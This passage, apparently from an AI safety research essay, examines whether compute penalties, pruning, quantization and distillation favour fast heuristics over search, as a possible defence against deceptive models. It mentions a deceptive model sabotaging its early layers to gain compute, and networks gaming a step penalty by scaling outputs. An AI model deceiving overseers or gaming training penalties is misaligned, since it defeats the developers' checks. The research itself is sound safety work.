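In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested difficulty directly and found that activations were sparser on harder tasks, the opposite of what a simple work measure would predict. They calculated how much of the residual stream's total squared size after the last layer was in the largest 10 percent of its entries. In Qwen2.5-7B, this share rose steadily with the difficulty of competition math problems. In Qwen2.5-3B, it also rose when they added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, going from 10 options to 15 and then 20.

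This experiment comes closest of these to testing search, because more options mean more candidates to compare. But a concentrated final vector doesn't show that the network did less work. A network could activate thousands of MLP units to compare 20 options and then write the result in a few large entries. The trend was also weaker and less consistent in the middle layers, where much of the comparison might happen.

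Jin and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity, arguing that training spreads the representation of well-learned inputs over more dimensions. In a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer they trained on artificial facts, the top 5 percent of entries initially held 27.5 percent of the total squared size. That share rose to about 32 percent, then fell to 27.8 percent while accuracy stayed high. If concentration measured economy, the model would have become less economical in the later part of training.

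### Active units in a search and in a set of rules

Counting active units does offer a plausible reason for search to use more compute than heuristics. In the earlier puzzle with 64 final positions, if scoring each position in parallel takes 50 active units, the search activates 3,200. A set of 5,000 rules with 10 units each would take up 50,000 units, but if only 2 percent of the rules apply to any given puzzle, only 1,000 units are active at once. The search would then activate more units than the rules, even though it needs fewer weights.

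The comparison changes if the search runs only when it is needed. A fixed circuit has to carry out both its easy and hard routes on every input, but a ReLU network can turn off the units for the hard route by giving them a large negative input. Suppose a quick rule activates 200 units and solves 90 percent of puzzles, and the network adds the 3,200-unit search for the rest. The average is then

$$0.9 \times 200 + 0.1 \times 3{,}400 = 520$$

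This is about half of what the large set of rules uses. The number of active units therefore behaves like the average-case computation that Colognese described, and preferring fewer active units could favor occasional search instead of a large set of heuristics. Search doesn't always need more active units than rules that perform equally well, so this measure does not pass the discrimination test in general.

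## Networks trained to choose how much to compute

In ReLU networks, training reduces the number of active units even though the loss has no term for them. Developers can also build networks whose running time varies and add a penalty for running time to the loss. Such a network passes the variation test on its actual running time, and the penalty supplies the pressure to reduce it. Experiments with these networks therefore test what a speed prior does when the developer has definitely included one.

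### Adaptive computation time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, designed a method that lets a recurrent network take a variable number of steps on each input. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly and carries a state from one step to the next. After step n, an extra unit turns the state into a halting score $h_n$ between 0 and 1. The network stops after N steps, when the scores add up to at least 1 − ε, with ε = 0.01:

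$$N = \min\{\, n : h_1 + \dots + h_n \ge 1 - \varepsilon \,\}, \qquad R = 1 - \sum_{n<N} h_n$$

The final output is a weighted average of the outputs at all N steps. Each step's weight is its halting score, except that the last step gets the remainder R, so that the weights add up to one. With scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after step 3 and the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

Training minimizes the prediction loss plus a charge for computation:

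$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \mathcal{L} + \tau (N + R)$$

Graves called N + R the ponder cost. It is 3.3 in the example, so with τ = 0.01 it adds 0.033 to the loss. N changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The method therefore treats N as a constant and lowers R by raising the earlier halting scores. If the first two scores rise to 0.3 and 0.7, their sum passes 0.99 and the network stops after two steps.

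The developer sets a penalty for each step, τ, and gradient descent determines how many steps the network takes under that penalty. Graves had to choose τ by hand and found that the results were quite sensitive to it.

### A geometric prior over stopping times

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the ponder cost with an explicit prior. Their halting unit outputs $\lambda_n$, the probability of stopping at step n if the network hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is then $p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j<n} (1 - \lambda_j)$, and the loss is

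$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_n p_n \mathcal{L}_n + \beta \, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_G), \qquad p_G(n) = \lambda_p (1 - \lambda_p)^{n-1}$$

$\mathcal{L}_n$ is the prediction loss at step n. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. $p_G$ is a geometric distribution that would average $1/\lambda_p$ steps if the number of steps were not capped.

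This is literally a speed prior, because it gives less weight to longer running times. The table gives the weights for $\lambda_p = 0.2$, where the average is five steps, and compares them with those of a prior that divides by running time, as $S_{Kt}$ does.

| Steps | Weight under $p_G$ | Relative to one step | Relative weight if divided by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
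| 5 | 0.082 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.0000036 | 0.000018 | 0.02 |

The geometric prior is gentler for runs of up to 12 steps and much harsher for long ones, because it penalizes the number of steps rather than its logarithm. Writing out the divergence shows the charge directly:

$$\beta \, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_G) = \beta \ln\frac{1}{1 - \lambda_p} \, \mathbb{E}[n] - \beta H(p) + \text{constant}$$

E[n] is the expected number of steps. With $\lambda_p = 0.2$ and β = 0.01, the value used in the paper's experiments, each expected step adds about 0.0022 to the loss. H(p) is the entropy of the stopping distribution, which is higher when the distribution is more spread out, so this second term rewards variety in stopping times. Banino and colleagues say they meant to encourage exploration rather than explicitly minimize steps.

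If the halting unit could produce any distribution, the best one would be proportional to $p_G(n)\, e^{-\mathcal{L}_n/\beta}$, the prior multiplied by a factor that grows as the loss falls. Stopping after five steps would be more likely than stopping after one only if the extra four steps lowered the loss by more than 4 × 0.0022, or about 0.009. At this setting, the prior therefore matters mainly for choosing between running times with nearly equal loss, as the original speed priors do for choosing between programs.

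This prior is over the stopping times of a single network, whereas the original priors are over programs. It can still affect which algorithm the network learns, because the penalty is smaller for weights that produce a good answer early.

### Scaling up the last output

The anonymous author who compared honest and deceptive programs in 2022 thought that an ordinary gradient couldn't adjust how long a network runs. A commenter on the post pointed to Graves's method, in which the output is an average weighted by halting probabilities. The author objected that this might not enforce a prior, because later stages could scale up their outputs to offset their low weights in the average. The commenter wondered whether that would be easy when all the stages share parameters, and the author suggested that the network could count its steps in its activations.

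Graves describes an earlier case of this in a footnote. He had trained networks to minimize the expected number of steps, calculated from the halting probabilities, instead of the number of steps they actually ran. The networks set the first halting score just below the threshold and the following scores to zero, then stopped at a much later step.

Suppose the scores are 0.98 at steps 1 and 10 and zero in between. The probability of stopping at step 10 is then 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, and the expected number of steps is about 1.2, although the network runs ten. If the output vector at step 10 is 500 times as large as the one at step 1, it still contributes ten times as much to the average. The networks shared weights across steps, so weight sharing doesn't prevent this trick.

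Graves's standard ponder cost counts the steps the network runs, so the ponder cost in this example would be 10.02 instead of 1.2. PonderNet avoids the problem by averaging the losses instead of the outputs. A larger output at step 10 does not change the loss at step 1, which still has 98 percent of the weight.

Averaging can also make the computation a model is penalized for differ from the computation it runs, without any scaling. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained looped models, which pass each token through the same block of layers several times. Some of their models learned from a weighted average of the states after all eight passes. The halting unit predicted an average of fewer than four passes, but tokens went through 7.6 to 7.9 under the standard rule, which stops once the halting probabilities add up to 90 percent.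 A token with an 18 percent probability of stopping at the last pass has reached only 82 percent after seven, so it runs all eight, however low its average.

### Variable compute inside a transformer

A transformer with early exits has an output layer after several of its layers, so a token can leave before the last layer. According to Wu and colleagues, existing models of this kind train every exit, and each exit's share of the loss doesn't depend on any halting unit. Suppose there are four exits with equal shares. A network with losses of 2, 1, 1 and 1 at successive exits has an average loss of 1.25, while one with losses of 2, 2, 2 and 1 has an average of 1.75. Both have the same loss at the last exit, but training favors the first network because it reaches that loss earlier.

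*Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* proposes a speed prior against deception in which a network can exit early and is penalized for later outputs. Colognese warned that too small a penalty would have no effect and too large a penalty would discourage computation the task needs. He also thought a model that was already deceptive could sabotage its early layers to get more time to compute.

Mixture-of-Depths models let tokens skip whole blocks of layers, and Mixture-of-Recursions models assign different tokens different numbers of passes through shared layers. Wu and colleagues note that the compute budget in both designs is fixed at training. If a developer lets half the tokens through a block, half go through it regardless of the weights. Gradient descent can change which tokens get the compute but not the total, so training doesn't favor using less.

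A mixture-of-experts model can get a similar effect from zero-computation experts. If a router picks eight experts for a token and three of them are zero-computation experts, the layer runs only five, whereas standard top-k routing would run all eight. Whether this creates a speed prior depends on the loss. If a balancing term holds the share of zero-computation choices at a level the developer set, the developer is again choosing the average amount of compute.

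Gradient descent has more control in Ouro, a family of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the models an exit gate that works like PonderNet's halting unit, with at most four loops. They chose a uniform prior, which gives every number of loops the same weight, because they didn't want a general preference for less compute. The divergence of the exit distribution from this prior equals a constant minus the distribution's entropy, so this term doesn't penalize extra loops.

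A second stage of training freezes the language model and adjusts only the gate. If one more loop lowers the loss on a token by I, the gate's target probability of continuing is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-50 (I - 0.005)}}$$

An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of about 0.99. With no improvement, the target is still about 0.44, so the penalty is mild. It also can't replace a slow algorithm with a fast one, because the weights that carry out the algorithm are frozen.

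Stopping early doesn't necessarily save operations either. Ouro's released code runs all four loops for every token, because later tokens may attend to what the deeper loops computed. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*. They changed the model to reuse the results of the last loop each token went through, which cut compute by up to 30 percent with little loss of performance.

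Batching limits the saving further, because a batch has to wait for its slowest token. In the models that Wu and colleagues trained to stop early, tokens averaged about three passes, but a batch of 32 sequences needed 4.4 to 4.7. The time needed to serve a batch therefore depends on the maximum number of passes, even when training penalizes the average.

### What happens without a charge

Networks that can choose their running time often run long unless training penalizes computation. Graves says that an unconstrained network tends to compute for as long as possible on each input. This is evidence against training having a speed prior of its own, which should make such networks stop early even without a penalty.

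Zhu and colleagues explain how this happens in looped models. Extra loops lower the loss at first, so training shifts the exit probability toward later loops. Those loops then get more of the training signal and improve further, which shifts more probability toward them, until the model always uses the last loop. They added the entropy term to prevent this. They also mention collapse to shallow depths as a known problem.

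*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar trend in models with about 200 million parameters and a maximum of three, five or seven loops. Most of the experiments had no penalty for looping. The expected number of loops began to rise rapidly once the prediction loss fell to around 3.3, whatever the maximum was.

This is evidence against a strong natural preference for short computations. It doesn't exclude a weak one, because the longer runs also lowered the loss.

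### Raising and lowering the charge

Graves trained 20 networks at each of many values of τ. In one task, parity, the network had to decide whether the number of ones in an input was odd. Without extra steps, the networks had an average error of almost 40 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With τ at 0.03 or below, the error was under 5 percent.

In another task, the networks applied up to ten logic gates in sequence. They made almost no errors when the time penalty τ was 0.01 or lower. With larger penalties, they used only one step and behaved exactly like networks without adaptive computation, which got about 20 percent of sequences wrong. The penalty suppressed the longer computation by outweighing a large improvement in accuracy, so this isn't a preference between equally good solutions.

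The results on addition are closer to that comparison, because the networks solved the task at every time penalty Graves tried. With the highest penalties, the networks took about one extra step for each extra digit, as an efficient method of long addition should. The penalty removed wasted steps and left a step-by-step algorithm.

Graves speculated that penalizing computation also changed the algorithm that networks used on the logic task, with some learning a single combined truth table for several gates. Looking up a combined result is more like a heuristic than working through the gates one at a time. Networks limited to one step made abruptly more errors when there were more than five gates, which fits this idea.

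PonderNet was less sensitive to its settings. Banino and colleagues varied $\lambda_p$ on parity, and the network failed only at 0.9, where the prior averages about one step. At 0.1 the prior averages ten steps, yet the trained networks used about three. The prior alone can't explain this, because if every step from the third onward had the same loss, the best stopping distribution would average well over three steps. Later steps presumably had a somewhat higher loss.

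Wu and colleagues varied β in language models with a geometric prior and a maximum of eight passes. They scored the prediction after every pass, as PonderNet does. With β = 0.01, the expected number of passes rose during training, and tokens still used more than six passes even under a rule meant to stop them very early. With β = 0.1, tokens could stop after about three passes with little loss of quality. With β = 1, nearly every token stopped after the same small number of passes, so the penalty had removed the variation between easy and hard tokens.

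Training with the stronger penalty also moved useful computation into the first pass. When Wu and colleagues forced every token in a 140-million-parameter model to stop after one pass, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 during training lowered the loss from 1.71 to 1.32 bits per byte of text. With the higher β, quality after all eight passes was slightly worse in this model and slightly better in a 370-million-parameter one.

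However, a shorter computation would have made these models only slightly worse. A model that Wu and colleagues trained with three passes was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained with eight. The experiment shows that penalizing computation can make it happen earlier, but it's a weak test of whether a penalty would eliminate a long computation that the task needs.

Mishra and colleagues saw a more drastic effect in a 160-million-parameter version of Ouro. With β fixed at 0.1 from the start, the later loops left the first loop's result almost unchanged. They solved this by starting with a very small β and raising it after the model had learned some language. Colognese had suggested starting with a strong penalty and reducing it until the model performs well enough. The fixed-β result suggests a risk in that order, because a model that has learned to rely on its first loop may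 not start using the later ones when the penalty falls.

*CHASE* (2026), which adds exit gates to looped models of a different architecture, also reports a need for balance. Too small a weight on the entropy term can make the exit distribution collapse, and too large a weight overregularizes it. The savings can be modest. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) reports about 6 to 10 percent fewer computation steps at a similar loss, in models with 70 and 410 million parameters.

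### Whether compute follows difficulty

Graves's more successful networks took more steps on parity problems with more relevant bits. Banino and colleagues trained PonderNet on parity problems with up to 48 bits, then tested it on problems with 49 to 96. PonderNet took about five steps on these longer problems, nearly twice as many as on the shorter ones, and remained almost perfectly accurate, while Graves's method did no better than guessing.

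A harder prediction doesn't always justify more computation, though. When Graves's networks predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time, they took more steps at spaces and punctuation but no more than usual on random ID numbers, which are very hard to predict but which extra computation can't make easier.

Wu and colleagues tested this directly on Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter model. They set the exit threshold very low, so tokens exited as early as the gate allowed, and grouped the tokens by the loop where they exited. They then measured the average loss per token each group would have had at other depths.

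| Loop chosen by the gate | Share of tokens | Loss after one loop | Loss at the chosen loop | Loss after four loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 30.6% | 4.02 | 2.35 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 38.8% | 7.21 | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 12.1% | 8.34 | 3.94 | 3.94 |

Tokens that stopped after one loop would have gained almost nothing from the other three, while those that used all four gained a lot. The gate therefore stopped most tokens at about the point where further loops no longer helped. A simpler rule, which stops once the state has almost stopped changing, may do nearly as well. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) cites a test by Ouro's developers in which the trained gate gave the best results and this rule came within one or two points of it.

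Mishra and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about the same family of models. At thresholds of 0.3 to 0.5, most tokens exited after two or three loops and almost none after one, and most exited at the same loop as the previous token. Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of threshold, since Wu and colleagues used 0.05. The gate can rank tokens well by how much computation they need and still give most of them similar amounts at an ordinary threshold.

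Mishra and colleagues blame the prior, which applies to every token separately. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to one loop and four loops. If an easy token always stops after one and a hard token always stops after four, each is penalized for differing from the prior, even though their average matches it exactly. Applying the divergence to the average over a batch removes this penalty. In small models trained with this change, stopping times varied much more from token to token. In the few samples the researchers inspected, commas and spaces tended to stop early.

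### Search within a single loop

The clearest results come from parity, logic and addition, which require step-by-step calculation but not comparing candidates. None of these studies compares a search with equally good heuristics, so they don't show that penalizing steps would favor the heuristics.

A penalty per loop may not penalize a search more than a set of rules. One loop of Ouro's smaller model contains 24 layers. In the earlier puzzle with 64 outcomes, evaluating all of them in parallel took 13 layers, so the search could fit into the first loop and incur no larger penalty than rules that also fit. Evaluating the outcomes one after another took 512 layers, or 22 loops, but Ouro runs at most four. The penalty would affect the choice only if the search needed two to four loops and the rules needed fewer.

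## Distillation, pruning and quantization

A penalty on loops affects a network while it trains. Developers can also compress a model so that it needs less compute or memory, mainly in three ways. Distillation trains a network (the student), usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of an existing network (the teacher). Pruning removes weights, attention heads or whole layers. Quantization stores numbers, usually the weights, with fewer bits.

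Developers use distillation, pruning and quantization to reduce the resources a model needs to run, but the gradient still only lowers the loss of whatever network the developer has chosen.

### How budgets select cheap models

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* attributes its speed prior to developers' limited time and compute. Under these limits, a model that runs more times per episode gets fewer episodes to learn from. With a budget of 1 million runs, a model that runs 10 times per episode gets 100,000 episodes, and one that runs 20 times gets 50,000. The post adds that longer planning brings diminishing returns in simple board games, and that new chips do more work in parallel but no longer do each step faster. Developers therefore have good reasons to use the least computation that is enough for the task.

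We can write this choice as

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \{\, E(a) + \mu\, C(a) \,\}$$

Here a is a design, E(a) is its error after training, C(a) is the compute it uses to run, and μ is how much extra error the developer accepts to save one unit of compute. Suppose an 80-layer model has a 10 percent error rate and uses 140 billion operations per token, while a 40-layer model has an 11 percent error rate and uses 70 billion. If μ is 0.02 percentage points per billion operations, E(a) + μC(a) is 12.8 for the larger model and 12.4 for the smaller one, so the developer picks the smaller one.

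C(a) depends on the design but not on the weights, so this choice only sets an upper limit. It isn't evidence that gradient descent prefers fast algorithms.

### What each method cuts

The table shows approximately what compression would do to Llama 3.1 70B, leaving out the operations for attention.

| Version | Memory for weights | Operations per token | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit weights | 140 GB | 140 billion | 80 |
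| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 35 GB | 140 billion | 80 |
| Half the weights set to zero | 140 GB in a standard format | 140 billion, unless the hardware skips zeros | 80 |
| Half the layers removed | 70 GB | 70 billion | 40 |
| Student with the same layers but half the weights | 70 GB | 70 billion | 80 |

Only the version with half the layers has a lower maximum number of serial steps. A student can have any shape, so distillation lowers that maximum only if the developer makes the student shallower than the teacher.

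Removing a layer has the same effect as setting its output weights to zero. The pruned network is therefore a possible setting of the original network's weights, so the number of layers in use passes the variation test. Because ordinary training could have ended at that setting, its effect on the loss matters.

### Removing the deep layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers from seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block of n layers, they compared the direction of the residual stream before and after it:

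$$d = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos \frac{x^{(\ell)} \cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)} \rVert \, \lVert x^{(\ell+n)} \rVert}$$

The distance d is 0 if the block leaves the direction of the residual stream unchanged and 1/2 if it turns the stream by a right angle. They removed the block with the smallest distance, which was usually a late one, as we would expect if late layers add little to an already large stream. They then repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning, which they called healing.

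They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. As they removed more layers, accuracy hardly changed at first, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama 2 models, about 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in Qwen models.

Unlike the MMLU score, the loss on ordinary text after healing rose slowly but steadily with the number of layers removed. The late layers were therefore lowering the loss even where removing them had no noticeable effect on MMLU. This limits the experiment as a pressure test. The versions with fewer layers did not have equal loss, so the experiment doesn't show what training would do if the late layers didn't lower the loss.

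In Llama 2 70B, accuracy on the GSM8K math problems also fell with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues doubted that this was because errors could build up over a long answer. When the model wrote out its reasoning for MMLU questions, its accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of pruning. They concluded that the deep layers may be less important for stored knowledge than for computations such as mathematical reasoning.

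The division isn't exact. Scores on HellaSwag, the test of everyday text completion, also fell immediately. Gromov and colleagues count it as a reasoning test, while *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) counts it as a knowledge test.

### Fewer layers or narrower ones

Two models from the chip company NVIDIA allow a closer comparison. NVIDIA cut Llama 3.1 8B to about half its size in two ways, removing layers to make one model and narrowing the layers to make the other. It then distilled the original into each with the same procedure. Von Rad and colleagues tested both models alongside versions of the original compressed in other ways.

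| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.38 | 76.80 | 30.20 |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 61.22 | 73.31 | 22.00 |
| Half the weights set to zero (Wanda) | 40.59 | 19.48 | 7.60 |
| Distilled, fewer layers | 60.87 | 29.95 | 5.60 |
| Distilled, narrower layers | 58.00 | 51.63 | 12.40 |

The shallower student did slightly better than the narrower one on MMLU, but averaged over all the knowledge tests, it kept 92 percent of the original model's performance, compared with 95 percent for the narrower one. The shallower student fell much further behind on both sets of math problems. This is good evidence that depth matters more for multi-step calculation than for recall.

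However, a drop in mathematics scores isn't a reliable sign of lost depth. The version with half its weights set to zero kept every layer and still did worse than the shallow student on GSM8K, although it had no distillation to repair it. Scores also depend on which weights are removed. Pruning methods choose them using sample text, and von Rad and colleagues used samples of reasoning to improve pruned models' reasoning scores by up to 50 percent in relative terms.

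Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested how well further training can repair a pruned model. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned the rest on answers written by the original model. The models recovered up to 90 percent of their original performance on multiple-choice tests, but usually less than 65 percent on tasks such as writing code or solving math problems. Even when they trained all the weights on GSM8K's training questions, the pruned Llama 3.1 8B scored only 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent before pruning.

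Pruning damaged some very simple skills. One pruned model multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately from the ability to write a long solution. They asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer, which takes a single forward pass. Pruning cut average accuracy to 29 percent, and fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss. NVIDIA's shallower student still had trouble with these sums after about 94 billion tokens of distillation.

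Pruning seems to have destroyed a particular computation that later training didn't rebuild. A shortage of layers probably doesn't explain the failure, since researchers have trained much smaller networks to do arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that recovery is impossible, and NVIDIA reported better results after further training on math, code and instructions.

*When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) seems to find the opposite pattern. In compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out long reasoning, the number of weights affected stored knowledge more than reasoning. This may be because such a model can spread a calculation over thousands of forward passes, so it needs less computation in each, but it can't recover a forgotten fact by writing more.

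A pruned model's recovery on one test can also be misleading. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that pruned models often did reasonably well on GSM8K after retraining on that dataset, but gave nonsensical answers to questions from other tests. When asked to sort numbers, they misplaced some, repeated others and left some out.

### Rare cases and fragile algorithms

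*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) had already reported uneven damage in image networks. It looked for images that a network classified differently after pruning. Overall accuracy had barely changed, but people also tended to find the affected images hard to classify, and pruning did the most harm on rare kinds of example. Heavy pruning caused much more uneven damage than quantization did.

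This is what we would expect from a network with many separate rules, because removing the least important weights would mostly affect rules that seldom apply. A search might fail differently. In an earlier example, 100 chess rules took ten gates each, while a search took 200 gates and was useless unless all of them worked. Suppose each gate is one weight, and pruning removes 1 percent of the weights at random. The chance that everything an algorithm needs survives is then

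$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90 \qquad \text{for one rule,} \qquad 0.99^{200} \approx 0.13 \qquad \text{for the search}$$

About 90 of the 100 rules would still work, but the search would probably be broken. Pruning would therefore favor the rules in this example, even though they use five times as many weights as the search. Real pruning methods avoid removing important weights, so they would do less damage. But the example shows that pruning can work against search because search is fragile, rather than because it uses a lot of resources. A result of this kind wouldn't pass the discrimination test for any measure of resource use.

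### Lower precision, same number of steps

Quantization changes a model the least of the three methods. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, reports that 8-bit reasoning models are nearly as good as the originals, while 4-bit versions can do significantly worse, especially on complex tasks. Quantized models also write answers of about the same length as the originals, unless the quantization is aggressive or the model is small. A quantized model therefore usually takes about as many steps as the original, within each forward pass and across the whole answer.

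The number of steps fails the variation test here because quantization doesn't change it. Quantization could still disadvantage long computations if each step introduced a small error and the errors added up. A search with many dependent steps would then accumulate more error than a short rule.

Kolawole, Jim and colleagues (2026), in *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope*, tested this idea on more than 30 looped models. In most of them, the state settles toward a fixed point as the loops continue, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Rounding the weights moves the bottom of the bowl slightly. If each loop shrinks the distance to the bottom by a factor L, and rounding adds an error δ per loop, the total shift is at most

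$$\frac{\delta}{1 - L}$$

With δ = 0.01 and L = 0.9, the state ends up within 0.1 of where it should be, whether the model runs ten loops or a thousand.

The experiments mostly agreed with this picture. A small puzzle-solving model called HRM solved 48 percent of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles at full precision and 14 percent with 2-bit weights. When Kolawole and colleagues added 16 final loops with 8-bit weights to the 2-bit model, it solved 45 percent. The 2-bit loops had still moved the model's state toward an answer, and the more precise loops were enough to correct it. But errors accumulated in an image generator whose state never settles. So rounding doesn't generally penalize longer computations, though it can penalize those that can't correct their errors.

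Pruning and distillation did far more damage. TRM, a similar puzzle model, could not solve any puzzles after losing a quarter of its structure, and neither could a smaller student distilled from it.

### Capabilities that a student doesn't learn

Distillation can also fail to transfer a capability when the student is as large as the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studies unlearning, in which developers try to remove a dangerous or unwanted capability from a trained model. Existing methods mostly suppress the capability, and a little fine-tuning restores it.

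In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on both languages. One student started as the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights. Both learned to match the oracle closely. But when the researchers trained them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual student relearned the language quickly, while the other took about as long to learn it as the oracle did.

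The two students had the same architecture and nearly the same outputs, yet one still contained machinery for Korean that training to match the oracle hadn't removed. This is evidence against a strong pressure to remove unneeded computation at equal loss, at least over a training run of that length. It's weaker evidence about running time, because the leftover weights may do very little on English text.

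The same approach worked without an oracle. Lee and colleagues suppressed a capability with a standard unlearning method and distilled the result into a randomly initialized student, which was much harder to retrain than its teacher. They also tried a cheaper version that only partly erases the teacher's weights before distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1 - \alpha)\, \theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha \beta N$$

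N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α determines how much of the teacher is lost. A higher α made the capability harder to recover but required more training to repair the student. At its strongest setting, the method produced a student that resisted retraining as well as a model never trained on the unwanted data, using 60 to 80 percent as much compute. It worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, where it lowered MMLU scores by about 5 percent, possibly because a limited budget kept the distillation short.

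None of this depends on the student taking less compute to run. The student started without any Korean and nothing in the teacher's outputs required it, so it didn't learn any. Similarly, a student trained on a deceptive model's cooperative answers would get the answers but not the reasoning behind them. Whether it developed similar reasoning would depend on its inductive bias and capacity.

### Learning chess from a search engine

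The gap between outputs and algorithms also appears when the teacher is a search program. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the outputs of Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that examines many possible sequences of moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes a rival network, calls this distilling a search-based algorithm.

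The researchers took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. One copy of Stockfish would need about 24 years to produce them. The largest transformer had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. Given a position and one legal move, it predicted which of 128 ranges Stockfish's estimate fell into.

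This model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so it can't have memorized the answers. Against other programs its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the data. By the standard rating formula, a player 414 points weaker should score about

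$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{414/400}} \approx 0.08$$

or 8 percent of the available points. The student and teacher therefore aren't equally good, as the discrimination test requires.

Some of the model's weaknesses come from its training setup. Its input doesn't include earlier positions, so it can't detect when a move would cause a draw by repetition. It also sometimes fails to finish a won game, because every forced win has the same estimate of 100 percent and it may switch between plans from move to move. Ruoss and colleagues added outside code to deal with both problems. In some winning positions, this code let Stockfish choose between the model's top moves. A chess master who reviewed the model's games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which could come from imperfect rules or too shallow a search.

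The student also takes considerable compute to run. A position has about 30 legal moves, and the model needs a separate forward pass for each. With 79 tokens per pass, choosing a move takes roughly 2 × 270 million × 79 × 30, or 1.3 trillion, operations. Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractically slow for computer tournaments. Distillation replaced a variable-length search with a fixed number of layers, but it didn't necessarily reduce the total computation.

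In the system Ruoss and colleagues describe, a network scores each legal move, and the program around it lists the moves, compares their scores and plays the best one. Under the definition used here, the system searches one move ahead, although Ruoss and colleagues describe it as playing without explicit search.

The network could also be searching as it scores moves. Its training rewarded accurate estimates regardless of how it produced them, and examining a few replies to a move is one way to estimate its value. The network could do this without Stockfish, and other researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside chess networks.

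The effect of depth doesn't settle whether the models search. Ruoss and colleagues trained smaller models with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7 percent with two layers, 40.5 with four, 79.5 with eight, 81.3 with 16 and 79.5 with 32. Accuracy changed little beyond eight layers, whereas a search that examined moves one after another should have kept benefiting from more. But the deeper models were also narrower, which could have hidden the benefit. A parallel search might also need no more than 16 layers, since looking three moves ahead in the earlier puzzle with 64 outcomes took 13 layers.

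## How to measure the computation that one behavior uses

The chess experiments changed the depth of whole networks, so they don't measure how much of any one network goes into choosing a move. A language model performs the same operations whether it is closing a quotation mark or adding two numbers, although closing a quotation mark presumably needs much less of the network. To compare a search with heuristics, we need to measure how much computation a single behavior uses in a network that always runs in full.

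Researchers have two main ways to measure the computation that one behavior uses. They can remove parts of the network and count how many the behavior needs, or they can leave the network intact and test how hard a problem it can solve without writing out any reasoning.

### The smallest set of parts that is enough

To ablate a part of a network, such as a neuron, researchers replace its output with a value that carries no information about the input. The size of a behavior's circuit is then the smallest number of parts that can produce the behavior while everything else is ablated:

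$$k(\varepsilon) = \min_S \{\, |S| : L_{\text{task}}(S) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

S is the set of parts left working, $L_{\text{task}}(S)$ is the loss on the task when only those parts work, and ε is the largest loss the researchers accept.

A network with n parts has $2^n$ possible sets of parts, far too many to try. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) gave each part an on-off switch and used gradient descent to lower a weighted sum of the task loss and the number of parts left on. They then adjusted the number of parts until the loss was 0.15, the loss of a model that gives the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The resulting count is only an upper limit on k, since a better method might find a smaller set. A cruder method, which ranks parts by their estimated effect on the loss, found much larger sets.

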